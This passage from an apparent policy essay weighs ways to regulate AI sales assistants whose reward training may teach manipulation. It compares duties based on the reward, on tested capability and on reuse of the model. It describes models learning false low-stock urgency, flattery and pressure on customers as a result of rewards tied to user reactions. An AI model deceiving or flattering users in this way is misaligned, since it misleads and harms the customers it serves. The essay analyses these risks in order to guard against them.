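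With this approach, a regulator can look up the reward before anyone gets hurt. The EU's newest AI bans, on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, use a related idea. Since December 2, 2026, providers may not offer a system whose "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless they have adequate safeguards. Legislators could write a similar rule for false urgency, but it would be harder to enforce, because a checker can recognise a sexual image by looking at it but needs stock records to tell whether a low-stock warning is false.

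The category is also too broad on its own, because it would include JD.com's shopping agent, which was trained on purchases but rewarded for predicting what the customer would choose. A company could escape a narrow rule by training on "customer satisfaction" instead, which can reward flattery. The rule would work better if it covered any reward that depends on users' reactions and required only a cheap test without human participants, such as counting the system's false claims before and after training. Retailers that only rewrite their prompts could be exempt, because anyone checking the system can read what they changed.

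### Duties that depend on tested capability

Google's critical capability level and the EU's code both start from what a model can do. This approach would treat a highly persuasive general chatbot and a sales model alike, which makes sense if the danger is deliberate misuse. It also removes the need to work out where the skill came from.

A threshold based on tests of manipulative skill would do little about the furniture assistant. Leading general models would reach any reasonable threshold long before a small model trained to sell sofas, and a model that pressures every client would pass if it did so clumsily. Regulators should require such tests for the largest models and for systems that give advice on savings or treatment, but not for every shop's assistant.

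### Duties that depend on reuse

The remaining option is to impose no requirements on the retailer until its supplier offers the weights, the reward model, the logs or the customer profiles for another purpose. The supplier would then have to hand over a short record of what it rewarded, what data it used and what its tests found. The company taking over the system would then test it in that company's own field before using it on clients or voters.

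This fits the problem best, because a habit the system learned from selling sofas becomes more dangerous when the system is used for something else. It would also add no costs for a shop that never shares its system. EU law already contains most of the necessary rules. Data protection law limits the reuse of personal data for new purposes, the political advertising rules limit it more strictly, and the AI Act's duty to help new providers covers much of the same information. Legislators could extend that duty to debt and pension advice and stop suppliers from avoiding it with a line in their terms of service.

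Openly released weights are the main difficulty. A supplier that publishes its model can't know who will download it, so the record would have to be published with the weights. A dishonest company could also have the sales-trained model write thousands of conversations, train a new model on them and claim the new one has no commercial history. Regulators could ask where the conversations came from but would have trouble disproving a false answer.

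Even without a change in the law, a debt adviser can ask for the same record in the rental contract, along with a copy of the model from before its sales training. The adviser can turn down a supplier that won't provide them.
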